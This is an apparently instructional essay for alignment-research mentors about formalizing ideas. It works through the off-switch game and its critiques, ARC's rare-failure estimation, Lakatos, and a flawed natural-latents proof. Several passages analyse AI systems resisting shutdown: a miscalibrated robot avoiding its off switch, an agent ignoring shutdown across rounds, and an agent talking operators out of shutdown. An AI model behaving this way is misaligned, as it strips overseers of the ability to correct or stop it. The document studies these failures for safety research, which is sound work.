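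Once the mentee has a definition, they can imagine that it has failed and look for the reason. Shimi finds this works better if he pretends to believe it has failed. He tried this on a later version of his own definition by looking for cases in which a goal and its opposite got almost the same score. He also treats feeling certain about a definition as a warning, because clean mathematics makes people overconfident.

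This advice is for people who formalize too readily. Shimi thinks it could harm people trained in philosophy or in social sciences other than economics, where formal models are rare or unpopular. They already distrust formalization, so advice to wait would reinforce a habit that holds them back. He encourages them to build more mathematical models and hopes that knowing how simple the mathematics can be will help them start.

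Goal-directedness is still a difficult concept. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal measure and algorithms for computing it, either for a known utility function or for a class of them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) found technical and conceptual problems in formal accounts of the concept and raised questions such as how to distinguish having a goal from merely being able to achieve it. Shimi's formula was probably premature, but the later disputes suggest that waiting would not have been enough.

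### How a precise target helped the Alignment Research Center

A precise problem can clarify an aim that is still partly vague. The Alignment Research Center's vault puzzle was easy to picture but hard to work on. A physicist who visited the Center writes in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that he could follow the puzzle as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments. He found the Center's newer problems "astonishingly concrete".

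The new problems come from estimating how often an AI system will do something catastrophic. Sampling, which means running the system on many random inputs and counting the failures, is impractical for very rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, by Eric Neyman, gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million runs in total.

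In 2025 the Center organized its research around the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that people can estimate any property of a neural network at least as well by reasoning from its structure as by sampling, with about the same amount of computation. They may need an explanation of that structure, but it should not be much longer than the network's description.

The first formal version was flawed because the explanation could contain the answer, which the estimator could then copy. The Center fixed this by having the estimator answer randomly drawn questions about the network and averaging its error over them. A short explanation can't contain all the answers, so it has to describe something about how the network works. The flaw would have been easy to miss if the idea had been stated only informally, as "understanding the structure".

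The Center went ahead before it could define everything. The principle requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a word nobody there can formally define. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator does not extrapolate from inputs it has tried to inputs it hasn't. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator adjusts for only those hundred inputs, out of perhaps trillions, so its estimate stays close to 0 until someone supplies a structural reason for the pattern. Neyman says the researchers' opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide their work.

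Neyman says that before this they had no particular benchmark for judging whether a method was good enough. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton describes how the team moved from earlier work on rare outputs to the principle, and to simpler networks with random weights. In 2025 the researchers solved several small problems, such as estimating how much of a sphere lies on the chosen side of each of many random planes through its centre.

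Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) then studied larger random networks, made of simple fully connected layers, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, without running any samples. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width when the target error is small enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

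Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center reports in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that work on these problems also clarified the overall aim, which led to more technical progress. The researchers now think they should explain everything inside a purely computational system, and take as given only facts about data from the outside world. They had expected to take some facts about a network as given too, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns to a chess program. But then they might also have to take it as given that a model tells the truth, and could miss a model that was only pretending to. The new aim is more ambitious, but it also makes failure easier to recognize.

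The most useful change for a mentor may be that the Alignment Research Center can now hand out parts of the problem. Winer suggests asking one academic to extend the method to transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, and another to study a system from physics. The visiting physicist got small projects that suited his background. In 2026 the Center also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the Center's algorithms for random networks.

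A concrete target can still miss part of the aim. *ARC's Outperforming Random Sampling Explained* points out that, for very rare events, a guess of zero already has a tiny squared error. If a network fails on one input in 10¹⁸, guessing that it never fails gives a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, far better than the expected squared error of about 10⁻²⁴ from sampling a million inputs. An estimator could therefore match sampling here without providing any information about catastrophes. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling in every case will do much better on networks with a lot of structure. Wu and colleagues found some encouraging evidence, as the advantage of their methods over sampling grew when the events became rarer.

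But their networks had random weights, so there was no learned structure to explain. Winer says the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving such structure, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Another part of the plan is to detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons. This sounds sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. The principle has clarified the part of the aim it covers, and the Center has mostly set the vaguer part aside for now.

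### Signs of bad timing

A mentor can often tell that a mentee has formalized too early by asking about one operation in the definition, such as why it divides by the value of the best action. If the mentee can only answer that it seemed natural, they have probably chosen arbitrarily among many possible formulas. The mentor can also return to an example that predates the definition. A good definition sometimes gives people a reason to change their minds about an example, but a mentee who changes their mind only because the formula gives a different answer has started to study the formula instead of the idea.

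It is also a bad sign if several weeks of results concern only the formal object and the mentee can't name an application that any of them would affect. The mentee can keep the work but put the notation aside for a few days, describe three applications in ordinary language, and check whether the definition provides what each application needs.

Mentees who have waited too long to formalize an idea tend to have the same conversation every week. Their claim is obvious on one reading and false on another, and they answer each objection by rewording the claim. New examples no longer change the idea. Two people may accept the claim but disagree about what it implies for the warehouse robot. The mentor should then ask for a small model of one application by the next meeting, and say that the mentee can discard it afterwards.

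## Writing the formal statement and computing its smallest case

Suppose the mentee agrees to bring to the next meeting a small model of the claim that a robot will let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a version small enough to check by hand. A robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and let her decide. It aims to benefit her but doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if she always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring to her.

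To reach a formal statement, a mentee could list the objects and their types, state every assumption, put the quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") in order, test trivial and extreme cases, and then compute the smallest nontrivial case. Each step tends to expose a different confusion.

### Objects and assumptions

*George Polya's tips for problem solving* starts with identifying the unknown, the data and the condition, and recommends writing down each part of the condition separately. Here the unknown is the robot's best move, the data are what the robot believes about the action, and the condition is how the human responds.

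Each object also needs a type, meaning the kind of thing it is and, for a function, its inputs and outputs. The payoff *u* is a number equal to the human's gain or loss if the action goes ahead, counting "off" as 0. The robot's belief is a probability distribution over *u*. The human's policy is a function that takes *u* and gives the probability that she allows the action.

Writing down the type of the policy makes it explicit that she has to know the true payoff, because her decision depends on it. This assumption is easy to miss in English. If her policy took no input, she would switch the robot off at random, regardless of the payoff, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot would then never gain by waiting for her.

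Types also show when people are using one word for different things. Wentworth, in *Selection Theorems* (2021), asks what the inputs to a goal are, and notes that some models use the outcomes of bets while others use states of the world or whole histories. "Letting people switch it off" is also ambiguous. In the off-switch game, one move covers both bypassing the human and carrying out the action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the robot separate moves for blocking its shutdown and for causing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a shutdown request, which someone might make without a button, and requires only that agents not try to prevent such requests in specified circumstances. A mentee's proof about a button doesn't cover an agent that talks its operator out of requesting shutdown.

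The assumptions come next. The robot maximizes the expected value of *u*, so the human's payoff is also its own. Its belief about *u* matches the distribution that *u* is drawn from. The human knows *u* and approves the action exactly when *u* is at least 0. The robot follows her answer. Asking her does not reduce the payoff, they play only once, and her answer is the robot's only source of further information about *u*.

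Mentees tend to leave out assumptions they take for granted, such as the assumption that asking questions carries no penalty. According to *solve a simpler version of the problem* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, complex problems often contain hidden assumptions, and simplifying a problem requires making some of them explicit. Most later work on the off-switch game drops at least one assumption from this list.

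### The order of the quantifiers

Ordinary sentences often leave out their quantifiers. *What Mathematical Logic Says about the Foundations of Mathematics* (2016) gives the example "the square of an odd number is odd", which means that for any number *n*, if *n* is odd, then *n*² is odd. Similarly, "a robot that is unsure" has to mean every robot with a certain kind of belief, and the mentee must say which kind.

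The order matters as well. "For every agent there is a button" means that each agent has a button that works on it, and the button can differ between agents. "There is a button for every agent", read strictly, means that a single button works on all agents, including those nobody has built yet. But in everyday English the second sentence can also mean the first, so two people can disagree about it for a long time without noticing why. Kurt Gödel's *Logic Lectures* (2017) include a clear example of the difference: for any number there is a greater one, but it doesn't follow that there is a greatest number.

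*A functional perspective on student thinking* (Vroom, 2022) cites evidence that novices tend to read "there is one for all" as "for each there is one", and describes a two-player game that education researchers designed to help. In the button example, one player chooses a button and tries to make the statement true, while the other chooses an agent and tries to make it false. They move in the order of the quantifiers. If the agent is chosen first, the first player can pick a button that works for that agent, but if the button is chosen first, the other player can look for an agent that knows how to disable it. A mentee who has proved only the weaker statement but claims the stronger one will lose as soon as the mentor names such an agent.

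### The proof and its extreme cases

The off-switch result is that, whatever the robot believes about *u*, deferring to an error-free human is at least as good as acting or switching off. The proof is short. For any value of *u*, the human picks the better of *u* and 0, written max(*u*, 0). Deferring is therefore worth E[max(*u*, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's belief. Acting is worth E[*u*] and switching off is worth 0, so the best the robot can do without deferring is max(E[*u*], 0).

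For every value of *u*, max(*u*, 0) is at least *u* and at least 0. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so E[max(*u*, 0)] is at least E[*u*] and at least 0, and therefore at least max(E[*u*], 0).

The mentee can now test the statement where it is most likely to look wrong. *Heuristics*, a set of university course notes, suggests trying small, extreme and degenerate cases. If the robot is certain that *u* is 10, deferring and acting are both worth 10. If it is certain that *u* is −5, deferring ties with switching off. Both ties are consistent with the result, which is only that deferring is never worse.

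A more useful test is a robot that thinks *u* is equally likely to be 1 or 100. It is very unsure what the action is worth, but deferring and acting are both worth 50.5, because the human would approve either way. So the claim the mentee started with is too strong. The robot must be unsure whether the action helps or harms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this condition in the second part of their theorem, where deferring is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to each. They also conclude that more uncertainty gives a robot a stronger incentive to defer. That holds for the bell-curve beliefs they plot, but a robot that is unsure whether *u* is 1 or 100 has no incentive to defer, and widening the gap to 1 and 1,000 doesn't create one.

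Extreme cases can catch slips in published work too. If a robot is certain that *u* is 10 and a human approves with probability 0.8, deferring is worth 8 and acting is worth 10, so deferring has a disadvantage of 2. The formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print for a robot with no uncertainty gives deferring an advantage of 8, because its two cases are swapped. Their general formula and their conclusion both give the right answer, but a mentee who copied the misprint into a new proof could lose a few days.

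### The smallest case that isn't trivial

Deferring ties with the better of acting and switching off if there is only one possible payoff, or two with the same sign. The smallest case without a tie therefore has one good payoff and one bad one. Let *u* be +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human approves the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.0. The robot therefore defers and gains 0.5 over acting, which is the expected harm the human prevents.

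If she instead chooses wrongly one time in five, she approves the good action 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 7.1, so the robot acts without her. The mentee can change other assumptions one at a time in the same way.

| Change to the game | Deferring | Acting | Robot's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 8.5 | Defer |
| Human errs one time in a hundred | 8.9 | 8.5 | Defer |
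| Human errs one time in five | 7.1 | 8.5 | Act |
| Human approves 90% of the time, at random | 7.65 | 8.5 | Act |
| Asking costs 1 | 8.0 | 8.5 | Act |

If the human supervisor has an error rate of ε, deferring is worth 9 − 9.5ε. This falls below 8.5 when ε exceeds 1/19, or about 5.3%, so the supervisor has to meet a fairly demanding standard.

The calculation also shows what kind of reliability the result needs. When she errs one time in five, deferring loses 1.9. Of this, 1.8 comes from stopping the good action and only 0.1 from approving the bad one. A human who approved everything would still leave the robot indifferent between deferring and acting. What drives the robot to act is the fear that she will stop something good. The mentee can now replace "the human never errs" with a weaker assumption that covers every belief: deferring is at least as good as acting when the human's refusals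 prevent at least as much expected harm as the expected benefit they block. (Deferring must also be worth at least 0, or the robot would switch itself off.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did consider human mistakes. Their example is a car that drives a toddler to preschool without an adult, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. In their model of mistakes, the human errs less often when more is at stake, and a number β measures how erratic she is. With β set to 2 in the two-payoff case, she approves the bad action 7.6% of the time but stops the good one only 0.7% of the time. Deferring is then worth 8.9, and the robot defers, so its choice depends heavily on which mistakes she makes.

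Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that, for a bell-curve belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the robot is willing to defer exactly when μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. Wängberg and colleagues (2017) thought that neither the bell curve nor this pattern of mistakes was usually realistic. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, they worked out the robot's choice for arbitrary beliefs and mistakes, and found that it depends on only five statistics.

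### Criticism and later versions

Quantifier order matters again when the human can err. For every belief that leaves some chance of both harm and benefit, there is an error rate low enough that the robot defers, but no single nonzero error rate is low enough for all such beliefs. In the two-payoff case, a robot that is 90% sure the action is good defers to a human who errs 1% of the time. With the same human, a robot that is 99% sure expects 9.80 from deferring and 9.85 from acting, so it acts.

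*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) makes this point with a robot that wants to book a hotel for someone. The robot thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first would be worth 40.5 if she never made errors. If her answers mislead the robot more than about 1.2% of the time, it books without asking. Neth adds that a sufficiently confident robot will do the same at any error rate above zero. This undermines much of the game's original appeal, which was that designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly. They now have to give the robot a sensible initial belief about those preferences, which may be just as hard.

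Neth also separates deferring from learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had treated as closely analogous. Learning something for free can't make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average, but a robot that defers must also do what the human says. In the two-payoff case, suppose a human who errs one time in five says no. The chance that the action is good falls from 90% to about 69%, but acting is still worth about 5.4 on average, so a robot that was free to decide after hearing the "no" would act anyway. A mentee who had defined "defer" as "ask the human" would have missed this difference, which is another reason to write down exactly what each move does.

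In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017; conference version 2018), Ryan Carey had earlier challenged the assumption that the robot's beliefs are correct. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A programmer's sign error has a 10% chance of making the robot compute +54 instead of −50. The error and the bad payoff occur together in one game in twenty, and the robot then takes the risky action whatever the human advises. These games lower her average payoff by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in a game, so her average payoff is negative whatever she does.

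Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot estimates that continuing is worth 54. If the programmers force it to obey a shutdown command, the human can get 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the point where she can press the switch if it can. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, even a correctly programmed robot shuts down and the human gets nothing. With a reward that exactly matches what the robot would otherwise expect, a slight benefit from avoiding the switch brings back the original problem.

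The theorem still holds, because it assumes correct beliefs and Carey's robot lacks them. Carey objects that people want an off switch precisely for the occasions when something else has gone wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, and a robot with no incentive to remove it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the robot's model as future work. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examined other assumptions. CIRL is the framework behind the game, in which a robot learns a human's goal by interacting with her, and corrigibility is willingness to accept correction. In comments published with the post, Gleave defends Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, saying that to Gleave's knowledge they never believed they had solved the problem under Carey's assumptions, and that any method can fail if someone implements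 it wrongly. Gleave also doubts that people would want an assistant that asks permission for every minor action. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not resolve Carey's practical worry about off switches.

Recent work has mostly tried to derive deference from different assumptions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result needs an AI that is already trying to maximize a human's payoff, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a separate utility for deference and ranks it above the task. This makes deference easier to prove because the designers put it in, but the proof no longer supports the claim that uncertainty leads to deference. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents usually treat their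 goals as settled, in which case the off-switch theorem would still be true but would not apply to them.

### What toy models hide

Leaving features out is sometimes harmless. Someone discussing *solve a simpler version of the problem* points out that the equilibrium ratio of males to females in a population hardly depends on how genes determine sex, so biologists can usually assume the simplest genetics. The mentee needs a similar reason, beyond convenience, for each feature they leave out.

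The off-switch game lasts one round, so a robot that shuts down gives up nothing later. Freedman and Gleave extend it to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down, it does better to ignore her, sit out the rest of the round and propose the other action in the next one. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "off" can restore deference, because she can then reject one action without ending the game. The failure came from an assumption in the original model that nobody would have thought to defend, that the human could say no only by pressing the switch.

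The choice of numbers can also hide a problem. A mentee who tried a 1% error rate only with the 90% belief would conclude that small errors don't matter. People tend to stop looking when an example gives the result they hoped for, so a mentor should ask what happens as each number moves towards its limit. The choice matters less for a counterexample, because one case is enough to refute a claim. Agrawal and colleagues chose beliefs with a mean of 0.48, conveniently just below the 0.5 above which a lone robot in their game stops deferring. Their example still refutes the claim that robots that defer alone will defer together. They also mapped the outcomes for a range of other beliefs to find out how common the failure is.

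In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, who did the work partly at MATS, two robots each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. Each robot is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them. When the other robot is off, each robot slightly prefers asking the manager (0.49) to launching its campaign (0.48). When both are active, a robot that asks lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the robot expects to lose money. Both robots therefore launch without asking, and this is the only pair of non-random choices that neither would want to change alone. If the joint payoff were the sum of the separate payoffs, both would ask. A mentee could not have found this problem in a model with one robot, however carefully they checked it.

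Some problems need more states of the world than the two-payoff case, where the human knows everything that matters and so the robot has no private information to act on. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four equally likely states. A computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and an AI has a file-deletion program that works on only one of them. The human knows which version the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the program is for.

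| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. Even though the human makes no mistakes, the human and AI do better if the AI runs the program for 1.0 without asking, which loses at most 1, and asks only about the program for 2.0. That is worth 7/4. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information makes the AI defer less often.

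*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for asking and another for human oversight. In its off-switch example, making the AI ask in both of the situations it can observe is worse than making it ask in only one, because the human then can't tell which situation the AI is in and may shut down a good proposal.

A robot may also fail to learn a goal from a human who makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses this with two candidate goals. Suppose the robot considers the goals equally likely, action A is the only best action under the first goal, and actions A and B are tied for best under the second. If the human chooses at random between tied actions and the robot sees her take A, it can be only two-thirds sure that she has the first goal. A mentee would miss this problem by trying only the case where the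 human has one possible action, so the robot learns nothing from her choice, and the case where each goal has a different best action, so the robot learns her goal with certainty.

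## Reading a failed proof

A mentee's proof can fail when a step is wrong or when the mentee can't get from one line to the next. The cause may be a false claim, a missing assumption, a definition that doesn't match the idea behind it, or a weak technique. These causes are easy to confuse. A mentee who decides a claim is false when they only needed a better technique drops a good idea, and one who makes the opposite mistake can spend a whole fellowship trying to prove something untrue.

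To tell them apart, the mentee can look for a case in which the faulty step fails and check whether the conclusion fails there too. If the conclusion still holds, the technique may be the only problem. If it doesn't, the claim as written is false, and the mentee should ask whether the case also contradicts the informal idea. If people would call the case a failure only because of the definition, the definition is wrong. Otherwise, the mentee should ask what the successful cases have that this one lacks. If all the cases they care about share a property that makes the step work, that property is probably the missing assumption. If not, they should give up the claim.

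A mentee who is stuck but has no faulty step to examine yet can write down the exact statement that would get them past the gap, then try to refute it.

Mathematicians have found important concepts by looking for missing assumptions. In the 1820s Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that a limit of continuous functions is continuous. But on the interval from 0 to 1, the continuous functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on approach 0 everywhere except at 1, where they all equal 1, so the limit has a jump. In the 1840s Philipp Seidel identified Cauchy's tacit assumption that the functions approach their limit at a similar rate everywhere. This condition is now called uniform convergence and is a standard topic in analysis courses.

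### Lakatos's classroom

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Seidel had discovered a general method. Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) uses a conversation in an imaginary classroom to describe the ways people respond to a counterexample. The pupils have noticed that for every polyhedron they try, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

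In the proof, the teacher imagines that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat on the blackboard. This leaves one face fewer, so the total for the flat network should be 1. Drawing a diagonal across a face adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged, so the teacher divides every face into triangles. The teacher then removes triangles one at a time, without changing the total, until one is left, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

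A pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away a face but no edges or vertices, so the total changes. This refutes a step in the proof but not the formula. Lakatos calls it a local counterexample that is not global. The teacher can repair the step by removing triangles only from the outside, in a suitable order.

A picture frame with mitred corners is a more serious counterexample because it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F is 0 instead of 2. The pupils could surrender and drop the formula. They could also declare that a picture frame was never a real polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Or they could keep the definition and list exceptions. But "all polyhedra except those with holes" fails for a small cube on top of a larger one, which has no hole but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Campbell's *Grappling with Monsters* also mentions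 this example. The pupils might then retreat to convex solids, which avoids these counterexamples but excludes many solids that obey the formula, such as an L-shaped block. Lakatos also describes monster-adjustment, which means reinterpreting the counterexample until it fits. One star-shaped solid gives −6 if its faces are 12 large stars, but 2 if they are 60 small triangles.

Lakatos prefers to look for the "guilty lemma", the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample, and make it a condition of the theorem. A picture frame with one face removed can't be stretched flat. The stacked cubes can be, but one of their faces is a ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't divide it in two. So the theorem needs one condition about the surface and another about the faces, and the proof shows why it needs each.

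Finding the right case takes some care. A plain block with a square hole through it gives 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, because its two ring-shaped faces cancel the effect of the hole. A pupil who tried this block before the picture frame would conclude that holes do not affect the formula.

In alignment theory, monster-barring often means saying "that isn't really an agent". Suppose a mentee claims that every agent resists being switched off, and the mentor mentions the robot whose goal is a full battery. The mentee could reply that a real agent has goals in the outside world. That restriction may be sensible, or it may be an excuse. The mentor can ask the mentee to state the new definition without mentioning shutdown, then apply it to the list of clear cases they wrote before they had a theorem to defend.

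Excluding a case is sometimes right. Campbell lists a cylinder among the monsters because it has no vertices. But Leonhard Euler, who published the formula, had set out to classify solids with flat faces, so cylinders were outside his scope from the start.

Lakatos's method continues after mathematicians repair the theorem. In the version quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (Corfield, 2009), they also look for the faulty lemma in other proofs and recheck anything they had accepted because of the refuted claim. Corfield doubts that this method, or any simple list of techniques, can account for how mathematical concepts change. He may well be right about the history, but a mentor still has good reason to ask for both checks, as a mistake in alignment theory showed in 2025.

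### The resampling proof

Two people, or a person and an AI, may predict the same events equally well while thinking about them in different terms. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one of them can be sure of translating the other's terms into their own. These terms are latent variables, quantities in a model that help explain the observations but are not directly observed themselves.

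A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave an everyday example. The temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. It is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions, at least approximately. The first, mediation, means that once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about your skin from the mirror, or about the mirror from your skin. The second, redundancy, means that you can learn as much about the temperature from either one alone as from both together.

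You can't read the exact temperature off a foggy mirror. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent stochastic when it stays partly uncertain in this way. A deterministic latent, such as whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog, can be almost completely determined from the mirror alone or from what you feel on your skin alone. Deterministic latents have a neater theory. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is a deterministic one that is nearly as good. They spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves.

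Their solution relied on resampling. A new temperature is drawn at random, with each possible temperature weighted by its probability given what you see in the mirror. Once you have seen the mirror, you can learn nothing more about the new temperature from your skin, because the draw depended only on the mirror. It is less obvious that you can still learn nearly everything about the new temperature from your skin alone.

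Wentworth and Lorell used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to make "nearly" exact. If the true probabilities are *P* and someone predicts with *Q*, the KL divergence is the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over all outcomes. It is an average penalty for using the wrong probabilities, which is zero when *P* and *Q* are the same and becomes very large when *Q* gives almost no probability to something that really happens. The mirror's redundancy error is the penalty for predicting the temperature from the mirror alone instead of from the mirror and your skin. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), they announced a proof that if the mirror and your skin both start with an error of at most ε, your skin's error for the new temperature is at most 9ε.

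The proof first shrinks the errors by replacing the temperature with a variable that equals the temperature with probability *p* and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error in the theorem by *p*. So if the theorem fails anywhere, it also fails for arbitrarily small errors, and it is enough to prove it for small errors.

Next, the proof replaces the KL divergence with a simpler quantity that approximates it when the two distributions are close, 2Σ(√*P* − √*Q*)², which is twice the squared Hellinger distance. Unlike KL divergence, the Hellinger distance satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

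The last step compares four predictions in order: the temperature predicted from the mirror, from the mirror and your skin together, and from your skin alone, and then the new temperature predicted from your skin. The average distance between each prediction and the next is at most √(ε/2), so the average distance from the first to the last is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this bound and doubling the result gives 9ε.

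### How the counterexample turned up

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the $500 as a Dovetail project, but Wentworth and Lorell published their proof just before the project started. Gillen and Harwood decided to study the proof and improve its bound instead. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they write that they found the fatal flaw after about 20 hours, then spent several days making sure of it.

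In August, Gillen commented that the shrinking step felt "like magic" and made him suspicious, though everything else made sense to him. Wentworth answered that it was basically the first transformation he had tried when looking for ways to turn one latent into another. By October, Gillen and Harwood had worked through the whole proof carefully and felt confident of every step.

Gillen and Harwood also wanted numerical evidence before trying to prove a smaller bound. Wentworth and Lorell had used an optimizer to search for the worst case and found nothing above about 8ε, and they expected 4ε might be provable. Gillen and Harwood's own search produced larger ratios than the theorem allowed. One of the two researchers was "totally convinced" that this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in the code. When they recomputed the example with software that kept many more digits,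 the ratio was still above 10.

Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases before publishing. In each case, nearly all the probability was on one outcome, and they too had attributed the results to numerical error. Wentworth gave Gillen and Harwood credit for actually checking.

Their suspicion of the numbers was reasonable. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, so 1 minus 10⁻¹⁷ comes out as exactly 1, and calculations with very small probabilities often go wrong. Even the more precise software, a Python library called SymPy, had a bug that occasionally lost digits without warning, and Gillen and Harwood eventually switched to Mathematica. Later in the thread, someone couldn't reproduce a ratio of 9.77 and got about 3.4 instead. The two calculations defined the ratio differently, with one dividing by the largest of the original errors and the other by their sum.

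The two checks were no longer independent. People had distrusted the search because they believed the proof, and they had become more confident in the proof because an optimizer found no violation. A mentee in this position should recompute the suspicious case with 50 digits and then with 100. If the result comes from rounding error, it will usually change.

### The exact step

After a failure, the mentor should first ask which step is wrong. Finding it can take several attempts. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen and Harwood showed that one of the terms the approximation leaves out doesn't disappear as the errors shrink. Wentworth replied that the proof multiplies this term by a probability that does go to zero, so the problem wasn't obviously fatal.

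A small example shows what both of them had noticed. Suppose there are two outcomes, 0 and 1, with *P*(0) = *z* and *Q*(0) = 0.01*z*. When *z* is small, outcome 0 contributes *z* ln 100, or about 4.6*z*, to the KL divergence, and outcome 1 contributes about −0.99*z*, for a total of about 3.6*z*. The approximation gives 2(√*z* − 0.1√*z*)² = 1.62*z*, plus a negligible amount. When *z* is 0.001, the true value is 0.0036 and the approximation is 0.0016. As *z* shrinks, both go to zero, as Wentworth said, and so does their difference. But the true value remains about 2.2 times the approximation, and a theorem about ratios requires the relative error to be small.

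The mismatch can also be arbitrarily large. If *Q*(0) is a millionth of *P*(0), the KL divergence is about 12.8*z* and the approximation is about 2*z*.

Wentworth and Lorell soon agreed. The approximation works when *Q*/*P* is close to 1 for every outcome. The shrinking step makes the errors small by making most outcomes rare, but it multiplies *P* and *Q* by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio. The shrinking step is correct, and so is the approximation when its condition holds. The mistake was using them together, which may be why careful readers who checked the proof step by step missed it.

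Finding the exact step that fails also shows how much of the proof still holds. Here, only the conversion back to KL divergence fails. The KL divergence is never smaller than the squared Hellinger distance, with no approximation, so the theorem's assumptions limit the length of each stage of the walk. The argument therefore still proves that your skin's error for the new temperature is at most 9ε, if the final error is measured as a squared Hellinger distance.

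### The smallest violating case

Gillen and Harwood's counterexample refuted the theorem but didn't make it easy to see why the theorem was false. They had tried and failed to reduce the counterexample to a simple expression. Lorell helped them strengthen it, using probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, until it was clear that no constant could replace the 9. Wentworth and Lorell then looked for simpler versions to understand why the theorem was false.

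The example needs only two smoke detectors. The one in the hall sounds if and only if there is a fire. The one in the kitchen sounds whenever there is a fire or burnt toast. Fire and burnt toast each have probability *s*. The latent variable is whether there is a fire.

Someone who hears the hall detector learns nothing more from the kitchen detector, so that error is zero. The kitchen detector sounds with probability 2*s*, and each time it does, someone who hears only that detector is left with two equally likely possibilities, so the error is 2*s* ln 2, or about 1.39*s*.

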